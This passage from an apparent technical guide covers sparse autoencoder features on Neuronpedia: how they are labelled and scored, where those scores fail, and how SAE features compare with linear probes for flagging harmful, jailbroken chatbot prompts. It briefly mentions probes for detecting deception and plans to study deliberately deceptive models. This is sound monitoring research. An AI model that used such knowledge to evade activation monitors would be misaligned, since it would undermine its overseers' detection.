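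Neuronpedia's page for this latent gives it the label "numerical values preceded by the dollar sign" and names GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model that wrote the label. The label has no score, although a language model has scored some other labels out of 100. A configuration panel gives the dictionary's width, its training text and the exact point in the model where it reads activations. Neuronpedia searched 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, for examples. The latent fires on 0.051% of tokens, or roughly 1,600 in a sample of that size.

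The page also lists the tokens that the latent's direction makes more or less likely to come next. The direction most strongly promotes "100", "300", "250" and "5", which gives some reason to doubt the label. The latent probably fires on the dollar sign just before the number, since a latent that fired on the amount itself would more naturally promote what follows an amount, such as "million".

A user could settle this by typing "The house cost $300 million" into the page's test box and seeing how strongly the latent fires on each token. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* presents the box as a way to check theories about a feature. These tests need a running copy of the model, and a separate page on the site lists the models and dictionaries that have one.

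A button next to the test box opens the steering control. The user sets a strength with a slider, positive to add the feature's direction and negative to remove it. The normal and steered models' answers to the same message appear side by side. Neuronpedia's *Steering* lists a limit of 240 requests an hour. Users can also vote on a label, write an alternative, comment, and add the feature to a list that others can open. Programs can fetch the same record through a public API, and Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers bulk downloads of some dictionaries, with others available on request.

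### An address belongs to one dictionary

The index number has no meaning outside its dictionary. In the example from the site's documentation, latent 650 in a layer-6 dictionary for GPT-2 Small is a feature for measurement. In a layer-8 dictionary for the same model, latent 650 has the label "dates of the week". The two share a number only because each SAE happened to store them at the same position.

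The same concept can appear at different indices in different dictionaries. Two layer-8 dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 latents, both have an entry about specific weeks, at index 16179 in one and 22976 in the other. "GPT-2's feature for weeks" could mean either entry. The full identifier removes that ambiguity, though its label can still change.

### Looking up days of the week

*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes three ways to search for a feature, such as GPT-2 Small's feature for days of the week. A label search compares the query with the labels' text. Search via inference runs a passage through the model and returns the latents that fire most strongly on it. TopK search by token also runs a passage through the model, but shows the top latents for each token.

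Only the label search can cover the whole site at once, so it is the natural place to start. At layer 8, the site has at least five entries that a search for days or weeks could return:

| Dictionary | Index | Label from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting, 1,536 latents | 650 | dates of the week | – |
| Feature splitting, 24,576 latents | 22976 | – | references to specific weeks in a calendar context |
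| All-layers set, 24,576 latents | 8931 | references of days of the week | days of the week and references to recently published reports |
| All-layers set, 24,576 latents | 7804 | dates and days of the week in text | occurrences of the word "on" indicating specific dates or events |
| All-layers set, 24,576 latents | 16179 | specific mentions of weeks or weekends | references to specific weeks or time periods in a schedule or report |

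All five latents read the same point in the model, so the differences come from the dictionaries and the labels. In the narrow dictionary, latent 650 looks like the closest match. In the all-layers set, Neuronpedia gives latent 8931 a second label that adds published reports to the days of the week. Its two labels for latent 7804 describe a kind of date and a preposition. The remaining two, latents 22976 and 16179, seem to be about weeks rather than days.

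The next step is to type the same few sentences into each test box:

- "The shop closes every Monday."
- "The treaty took effect on 4 March."
- "A newly published report criticised the plan."
- "We spent the weekend at the coast."

If the older label for 7804 is right, the latent should fire on "Monday" and on "4 March". If the newer one is right, it should fire on the word "on" in the treaty sentence and stay off in the shop sentence. "The shop closes on Monday" would be a poor test, because the latent would fire somewhere in it under either label and only the exact token would differ. The report sentence is a similar test for 8931, since it contains no day of the week and the latent should stay off if the older label is complete.

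The researcher should then test all seven days, along with "Mon" and "Mondays", because a label that fits Monday may not fit Sunday. In this series, the dictionary with 768 latents has a single weekday latent, while the one with 49,152 has latents for individual days, so a latent in the larger dictionary that fires on Monday but does not fire on Tuesday may be working correctly. A useful record is a table of sentences and latents that shows how strongly each latent fires on each token and gives each latent's full identifier.

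The lists of promoted tokens are a further check, especially on latents with similar labels. Bricken and colleagues found a latent in their 512-latent dictionary for "the" in mathematical writing, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower latent in the 16,384-latent dictionary, for machine-learning text, promoted "dataset" and "classifier". Only the top of each list is worth comparing. For example, Bricken and colleagues also found two latents, in separately trained transformers, that fired almost identically (a correlation of 0.98) on abbreviations of a journal's name. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, but their effects on other tokens were mostly noise, and their effects across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated.

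### The base64 latent that became three

Bricken and colleagues used a comparison like this to explain why the single base64 latent in their 512-latent dictionary became three in the 4,096-latent one. They had noticed that one of the three failed to fire on some base64 strings. When they compared where the latents fired, the three together seemed to cover the same tokens as the single latent.

The letter latent and the digit latent promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent promoted digits much less. The researchers think this difference comes from tokenization. The model's tokenizer turns two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The distinction is useful to the model, but few people would think to search for it.

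The third latent had no obvious rule at first. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, so the researchers decoded the strongest examples for all three latents. Only the third latent's examples contained encoded text.

Someone who found only the digit latent, tested it on a few digit-heavy strings and called it "the base64 feature" would have had a plausible label but a detector that missed most base64. The researchers understood the missed cases only after looking at the neighbouring latents and a smaller dictionary.

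### How a lookup goes wrong

The most deceptive failure is a good label on a latent that misses cases, as with the "starts with S" latent that didn't fire on "short". To find the missed cases, the user has to supply words or passages on which the latent should fire. Lin used the API to test a latent that seemed to mean "starts with Z", in a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B, on 427 words beginning with Z from a Scrabble list. The latent fired on all of them, which is good evidence that it misses few such words. The test included no other words, so it doesn't show how often the latent fires when it shouldn't.

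A search can also return several entries that each match in part. For "positive sentiment", one Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent labelled "positive sentiments and recommendations regarding experiences or services" on Neuronpedia and another labelled "expressions of positive sentiment or approval". A user who picks the first may end up studying customer reviews. Sometimes only an old label matches the search. One Gemma 2 9B latent on Neuronpedia has the labels "phrases related to manufacturing and its processes" and "code, math, or coordinate notation", so a search for either topic could lead to it.

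An empty result is even easier to misread, because some latents have no label and a label search cannot find them. There is one in Neuronpedia's million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and another in its 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The data that Lin released in March 2025 had more than 60 million entries and more than 50 million explanations. Based on those round figures, perhaps one entry in six had no explanation, or more if some entries had several.

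Searching with text avoids that problem but introduces another. The TopK search hides latents that fire on too large a share of tokens, because these clutter the results, and Lin had to raise the threshold to find the Z latent. On Neuronpedia's page for the 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary, the threshold stands at 0.75%. A dictionary of that width with an L0 of 35, the lowest in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 series, has latents that fire on 4.6% of tokens on average:

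$$\frac{35}{768} \approx 4.6\%$$

With 98,304 latents and an L0 of 44, the average latent is active on only 0.045% of tokens. The same threshold could therefore hide much of a small dictionary and almost none of a large one. It would hide the broad latents first, so a user who didn't change it might conclude that the model has only narrow concepts.

Even when the search works, a concept may be missing from one dictionary and present in another. For example, the smallest GPT-2 dictionary lacks the "make sure" latent, and its nearest entries are for words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect". An empty result shows at most that the search could not reach a latent for the concept in that one dictionary.

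In an old citation, a loose reference to "a Gemma 2B feature" can easily lead a reader to the wrong model. Gemma-2B is Google's first-generation model with two billion parameters, whereas Gemma-2-2B, the model in Gemma Scope, belongs to the second generation. Neuronpedia still has pages for a release called "Initial Gemma-2B SAEs", although by October 2026 its home page listed neither the release nor its model.

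You can also start from a sentence instead of a concept. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind remark that if you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the latents that activate don't seem to correspond perfectly to a crisp explanation, and that weak activations often look uninterpretable. These are informal impressions rather than measurements, but the team had trained hundreds of SAEs. Their remarks also suggest that searching by label is biased toward latents that somebody managed to describe.

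### Comparing dictionaries

The site's launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, lists searching and comparing across SAEs among the ways it could help researchers work together. The common page format makes comparison much easier, because a user can test the same sentence on a Goodfire latent and on one from an independent researcher without learning two tools. Neuronpedia also saves the results of searches and steering runs, so a paper can link to the test as well as to the feature.

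The site publishes benchmark scores for some dictionaries. Lin reports a mean absorption score of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE with the Z latent. Such a score helps a user choose a dictionary, but it is an average, so a user can learn little from it about any one entry. Researchers who train their own SAE can produce similar feature pages with *SAEDashboard*, a free tool from Decode Research.

The site is weaker at connecting entries across dictionaries. Search via inference covers one set of dictionaries at a time. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page defines a set as SAEs that use the same method at the same kind of place in different layers. In Bloom's feature-splitting release, each width is a separate set, so comparing eight widths on one sentence takes eight searches. Feature pages list the latents with the most similar directions, but on all five pages in the table above, the list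 only includes latents from the same dictionary. The pages also don't show whether a latent adds information that a smaller dictionary lacked or only divides information it already had differently. Bussmann and Leask developed this distinction for comparing such dictionaries in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*.

Users can collect related entries in a list by hand. Bricken and colleagues used a more systematic method to trace splitting. They computed the cosine similarity between two latents' activations on a shared text, once on only the tokens where the first latent fires and once on only the tokens where the second does. They linked the pair if the higher value exceeded about 0.4.

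Keeping the higher value matters when one latent is much broader than the other. Suppose a broad latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires at strength 1 on 25 of them. On the broad latent's tokens, the similarity is

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{25}} = 0.5$$

On the narrow latent's tokens, the similarity is 1 because both latents fire equally on all 25. The method therefore identifies the narrow latent as part of the broad one, whereas an ordinary comparison would give only a moderate similarity.

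Neuronpedia's stored examples are probably too few for this calculation. The 2025 release had about 3 billion activation records for 60 million entries, or around 50 per entry. The researcher would have to download both dictionaries and run them on the same text. This is possible because the weights are open and each page has loading instructions.

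## Naming a feature and testing the name

Language models write most catalogue labels after reading passages on which a latent fires. Another model often grades the label by using it to predict where the latent will fire. A high grade shows that the label predicts firing well, but it doesn't prove that the label is right.

### Writing and scoring a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a three-step open-source pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each latent fired. The choice of text affects which latents fire. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired on that text, compared with only 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

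Next, Llama 3.1 70B received 40 passages of 32 tokens each for every latent, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. It then generated a short description of the latent. This step costs about $200 per million latents.

Finally, a scoring model received the description and a mix of passages, and predicted which ones the latent fires on. In detection scoring, it judged whole passages. In fuzzing, each passage had some tokens marked, and the model judged whether the latent fires on those tokens. An older method, simulation, predicts the latent's strength at every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. It costs at least five times as much.

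The choice of examples also affects the label. When the explaining model was given only the strongest examples, it wrote short, specific labels that missed many weaker activations. Examples from the full range of activation strengths led to labels that covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A developer who uses only the strongest examples to both write and score labels will not notice the weaker activations they miss.

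### Three questions behind one score

Three tests check whether the label "contracts" fits a latent. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that involve a contract. Recall is the share of contract passages on which the latent fires. The third test is whether changing the latent changes the model's output in the way the label implies.

Some papers swap precision and recall because they treat the label as the predictor and the latent as the thing to predict. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that automatic descriptions have high recall and low precision in this sense, meaning they cover the latent's firings and much else. Someone using the latent as a detector would describe the same result as high precision and low recall.

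In an invented example, a tester runs 10,000 passages through a model, and 200 of them are about contracts. The "contracts" latent doesn't fire on the 80 that are about leases, because a narrower latent for leases has absorbed them.

| Invented counts | About a contract | Not about a contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 120 | 5 | 125 |
| Latent does not fire | 80 | 9,795 | 9,875 |
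| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

$$\text{precision} = \frac{120}{125} = 0.96 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{120}{200} = 0.60$$

The usual score barely registers the missing leases. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical test set of 50 passages on which the latent fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't. A scorer that knows exactly what a contract is would get about 48 of the first 50 right. The second 50 would contain, on average, only

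$$50 \times \frac{80}{9{,}875} \approx 0.4$$

leases. The label would therefore score about 0.98, although the latent misses 40% of contracts. About two such test sets in three would contain no lease at all. If the tester instead collected 50 passages about contracts, the latent would fail to fire on around 20 of them.

The third question needs an experiment on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes words about war. The inputs and outputs together suggest something like "trade war", which neither would suggest alone. The paper also compares labels based on a latent's input with labels based on the words it promotes, for 100 latents whose labels had passed both an input test and an output test. The two labels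 were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a score for the effects of changing a latent. A good detection or fuzzing score is therefore no reason to expect steering to match the name.

### Well-scored latents that miss cases

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for missed cases without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires and had it write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

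They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages resembling their own examples, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

Some new passages might have failed to activate their latent because they were poor imitations. To check this, people rated 62 of the failed passages without knowing where they came from. The raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for a control group of real examples.

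Most latents scored well, but average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also declined with size in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. These figures cover fairly common latents with simple triggers, because the method requires 15 examples from two million tokens and drops latents that depend on a long context. These criteria excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries.

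A latent can have high sensitivity without having high recall for its label. In the invented example, a model shown only sales and employment contracts might write ten more of those kinds, and the latent would fire on all of them. Testers would find that it misses leases only if they tested it on texts chosen to fit the label "contracts".

### Good scores from random networks

A latent's label and score can also be accurate even if the latent reflects nothing the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on normal Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

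In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance in a control that replaced each token's usual vector with fresh random noise. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

A likely reason is that a random network's activations still carry information about the current token. Most latents from the random models fired on only one token or a few. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to name, and its activations are easy to predict, even if the network has learned nothing about days. In the trained models, latents responded to more varied tokens in later layers, so the SAEs from trained and random models did differ, but the score didn't reflect that difference.

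Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point throughout training, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The labels for this SAE's features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. These directions depend largely on the random seed, so a different seed should produce a different list of features with about the same score. A high score is therefore almost no evidence that a listed feature is one of the language model's own units.

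### Scoring the same latents again

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far scores depend on the test itself. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the label. For Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable method overall. Even so, the ten best-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as little as chance would predict. Someone who picks the best-scoring features from a catalogue is partly picking the ones that were lucky in the draw.

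Averages over a whole dictionary are much steadier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its measures. Five runs of the label test on one Gemma Scope SAE gave an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs.

The audit used three tests. Chanin first repeated each measure on the same SAE with new random seeds. The second test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to check whether SAEs that recovered more of those features scored better. In the third, Chanin followed SAEs through training to see whether their scores improved and distinguished one SAE from another.

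| Measure | What it tests | Variation between repeat runs | Agreement with known features | Tells similar SAEs apart? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | Whether a few latents can classify text, on 113 datasets | 0.2% | As for sparse probing | Slightly | Most reliable of the six |
| Sparse probing | The same, on 5 datasets | 0.3–1.2% | Good | No | Sound, but too coarse for similar SAEs |
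| RAVEL | Whether edits change one fact and leave others alone | 0.2–2.8% | Not testable | Slightly, on one score | Accuracy unknown |
| Automated interpretability | Whether labels predict firing | 0.5% | Not testable | No | Repeatable, accuracy unknown |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents harms only the intended classifier | 3–39% | None at the standard setting | No | Avoid |
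| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents removes a classifier's bias | 3–6% | Negative at some settings | No | Avoid |

The two rejected measures can both fall as an SAE trains, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. At its standard setting, SCR also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish SAEs that differed in a single setting, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

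The most important result for names is the gap in the automated interpretability row. Chanin could not check this measure against known features because artificial features have no text to describe. The measure's average also counts every sampled latent equally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the latents contributing most to total activation were systematically less interpretable, so a dictionary's average can overstate the quality of the labels a user sees most often.

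### Bad labels and awkward latents

When a name fails, the first thing to try is a better description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases. Neuronpedia had labelled one latent as web development instructions. Passages written from that label didn't activate it at all, but passages about the programming language Dart did. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

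Better labelling methods can fix many such errors. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures a label's clarity, which is high when passages written from the label activate the latent much more than random text does. For a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 latents, an improved prompt raised average clarity from 0.43, the score of Neuronpedia's labels at the time, to 0.57. For a dictionary of 65,000 latents, it rose from 0.29 to 0.46. In *SAGE* (2025), a model proposes several explanations for a latent, tests them on the SAE and revises them.

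The wider dictionary still had lower clarity after the rewrite. Puri and colleagues suspect that it divides concepts so finely that the differences are hard for the explaining model to describe. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats a concept and a latent as two sets of inputs that need not match. A new label can pick out a different set of inputs, but only retraining the SAE changes the latent's set.

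In the invented example, "contracts other than leases" is a better label. It fits 120 of the latent's 125 firings, and the latent fires on every contract the label describes. But anyone who wants to detect all contracts would still have to add the lease latent. If the latent also missed software licences and any contract that mentions a football club, an accurate name would have to list all these exceptions, and any shorter name would mislead.

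The sensitivity test helps to tell the two problems apart. If a latent fires on passages modelled on its examples but not on passages written from its label, the label is probably wrong. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in early trials, where adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. If the latent often fails to fire on both kinds of passage, its examples don't show where it stops firing, so a new label based on them is unlikely to help.

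### A minimum test for a name

Before relying on a name, a user should carry out at least these steps:

1. Write down what the name covers, including its main subtypes. For "contracts", these would include leases, loans and employment contracts.
2. Take 50 new passages on which the latent fires, weakly as well as strongly. Have a person, or a model that didn't write the label, mark which ones contain the concept. This estimates precision.
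3. Collect at least 50 passages that contain the concept, without using the latent to find them. Count the misses separately for each subtype. This estimates recall.
4. Look at passages where the latent does not fire but one with a similar direction does. Absorbed cases are likely to be among them.
5. If the name will support a claim about behaviour, turn the latent up and have a judge pick its outputs from three sets, two of them produced with other latents. Guessing gives one in three.

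*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses several of these safeguards at scale. It takes its naming and testing passages from different articles, has two language models test each other's labels, and includes the harder cases from step 4. Step 5 follows Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

The test should be repeated with a second set of passages, because scores for single latents vary so much between draws. The judge should also try another latent's label on the same passages, and that label should do no better than chance. Fifty passages are enough to expose a bad name, but even if the latent fires on all 50 in step 3, it could still miss up to about 6% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passages without a miss.

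## Detecting a concept with features or with linear probes

A company that runs a chatbot may want to flag harmful requests. It could have a second language model read every conversation, but this could double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the chatbot. Reading the chatbot's own activations is much cheaper because the chatbot has to compute them anyway. The company can monitor one named feature, combine several features, or train a linear probe on the raw activations without using the feature catalogue. Researchers have compared these options on the same data since 2024, and the linear probe has usually done at least as well as the features.

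### How to build each detector

All three options need labelled examples, here prompts marked as harmful or harmless. For a single-feature detector, the developer measures how well each latent in the dictionary separates the two groups and keeps the best one. A prompt has many tokens, so the developer must also decide how to get one number per prompt. A common choice is max-pooling, which takes the latent's highest value in the prompt. The alternative is to read the latent at one fixed position, such as the marker that ends the user's turn.

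A sparse combination uses $k$ latents instead of one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, and keep the top $k$. They then fit a weight for each:

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen latents, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, and a higher score $s$ means the prompt is more likely to be harmful. The procedure can fill some of the gaps described in the last section. If a "contracts" latent doesn't fire on leases, for example, the procedure can add the lease latent, provided the labelled examples include leases.

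A few yes-or-no rules can also replace the weighted sum. Goodfire built a small decision tree that classifies the sentiment of financial text using three Llama 3.1 8B features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was right 75% of the time with little tuning. Such a classifier is easy to read, but its accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often always guessing the most common sentiment would be right.

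A linear probe skips the SAE and puts a weight on every number in the activation vector $x$:

$$s = b + w \cdot x, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$, the estimated probability of harm, is high for the harmful examples and low for the others. This is logistic regression, usually with a penalty on large weights. An even simpler method, difference-in-means, sets $w$ to the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The essay *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls linear probing "the dumbest possible technique". For Gemma 2 9B, the model in DeepMind's test below, a probe has 3,584 weights and one offset, so running it takes almost no compute.

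In most SAEs, a latent is already close to a linear probe, because its encoder row is a set of weights on the same activation vector that a probe reads, followed by a cut-off. Given enough labelled data, a trained probe should therefore do at least as well as the best single latent on text like its training data. A detector limited to a few meaningful latents might still do better on unfamiliar text. It has less room than a probe with thousands of free weights to pick up accidental patterns in the training set, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless prompts.

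### DeepMind's harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this argument and published the results in March 2025. They mainly wanted to find out whether SAEs could compete with a standard method on a task that people outside interpretability care about. Their work on fine-tuning SAEs with chat replies was part of the same project.

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, the layer that gave the most reliable results. A harmful request kept its label whether or not the model refused it, even when it came with a successful jailbreak.

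The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added several kinds of jailbreak to some of the harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and used kinds of jailbreak and harmless rewording absent from training.

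The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single latent did worse on all three. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap, and in some cases the best latent came close to the probe on the new prompts but did not match it.

The researchers then tried combinations of 2 to 50 latents. Combinations of five or more performed nearly as well as the linear probe, but usually fell slightly short. They separated familiar prompts almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, while the linear probe kept its accuracy, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Choosing the latents by difference in averages gave similar results to choosing them with a regression that pushes most weights to zero.

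Part of the gap comes from information that the SAE loses, which matters little for familiar prompts but much more for new ones. The team trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared them with probes on the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, the probes on the reconstruction scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on the new ones. With the fine-tuned SAEs, they scored 0.0024 and 0.039 lower.

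The linear probe's score was nearly perfect, so the best an SAE could have done on this test was to match it. The researchers say they would have been satisfied with a score close to the probe's.

The SAEs also revealed flaws in the data that could have misled the linear probe. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating the two groups seemed to fire on question marks, because only the Alpaca prompts included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The researchers found other formatting differences in the same way, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them. Without this clean-up, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on new prompts. The team doubts that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, but notes that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the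 text on which an ordinary probe scores highest.

### Why the team moved away from SAEs

After this project, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. The team says the probing results were disheartening but would not have led to this decision on their own.

Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, steering and unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did. When SAEs did succeed in a fair comparison, it was mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. The team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should not have been so hard to find.

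SAEs also have known faults, including absorption, composition, missing features and latents that often fail to fire, and the team doubted that researchers could fix them all. It thought the field had invested in SAEs in the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability, and that the investment looked too large as that hope faded.

Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained model behaviour, suggesting hypotheses and finding flaws in datasets. They wanted further SAE research to focus on understanding and fixing the known faults rather than on small gains in reconstruction, and they named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. They were also interested in SAEs that take less compute to train. Users who no longer expect the true list of features might accept a somewhat worse dictionary for a large saving in compute.

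The team planned to turn to model diffing, which looks for what changed between two versions of a model, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which described a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards specific safety problems, with progress measured on concrete tasks. The team had not abandoned SAEs, since it released Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

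### Whether probing is a fair test of SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to how the team interpreted its results. Many researchers had hoped that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. Marks argued that the probing experiment tested neither hope, so a poor result doesn't show that an SAE's concepts are blurred or incomplete. Even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier that used a few of those concepts might do no better on new data than an ordinary probe.

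On this view, the experiment tested the more general idea that classifiers perform better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks thought the arguments for this idea were fairly weak from the start. If the idea is false, interpretability as a whole has lost a possible use, but SAEs are no worse than before.

Marks thinks a fairer test is to have people read the latents' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues excluded gender-related latents from a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. This stopped the classifier from relying partly on gender, and it didn't require data that separated gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

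A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is the kind of concept a useful SAE should capture. They would have accepted a score slightly below the probe's, but a clear gap suggested to them that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because it was a poor SAE or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In the second case, the gap would not be a flaw in the SAE, but a user who searched its catalogue for harmful intent would still not find a good detector.

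Another reply compared SAEs to clustering methods, which sort data into groups that aren't specified in advance. Such methods can suggest useful ideas even if their groups aren't the only correct ones. Marks agreed and reported always having treated SAEs this way. Marks thought the results should matter most to people who had hoped to make a model safe by listing everything inside it.

Marks's logic is sound, because a complete dictionary need not give the best classifier. But the reconstruction test is a more direct test of completeness than the sparse probes. It shows that these SAEs lost information about harmful intent that was present in the model.

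The remaining disagreement was about data. Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in cases where developers can't obtain examples that isolate the behaviour they want to control. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that distinguish a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer its user believes. One participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often face this problem if they put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. A linear probe is hard to beat if developers can usually create suitable data, but they can't train one without it.

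### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Harmful intent is only one concept, and linear probes detect it unusually easily. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the five researchers, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.

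With enough SAEs and enough tasks, some SAE probe will beat the ordinary probe by luck. To guard against this, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then sees its test score. They first gave this practitioner five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and then added SAE probes. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the practitioner's test scores.

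With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

They also changed the text between training and testing on eight tasks, and the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to spot the phrase "living room". An SAE latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The label is accurate for English text but does not indicate that the latent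 may not work in other languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to the test that Marks favours, but used a language model instead of a person. On three of the eight tasks, the model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels seemed, and the researchers dropped the less relevant ones. On two of these tasks, keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on the changed text by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the text. The main problem was that relevant latents stopped working, as the "living room" latent did in French.

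The labels were also a poor guide to which latents made good detectors. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a developer searching the labels for Italy would have missed it. A developer who chooses by score instead may end up with a latent that has nothing to do with the concept. The best latent for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency reached 0.782, but it fired on strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation, and probably worked because of an accident of the dataset.

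A dictionary's width made little difference to its average score in this study. SAEs with more active latents per token did better, and so did probes that used more latents, so the sparsest and most readable dictionaries tended to be the worst detectors. The study also compared eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024, up to and including Matryoshka. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

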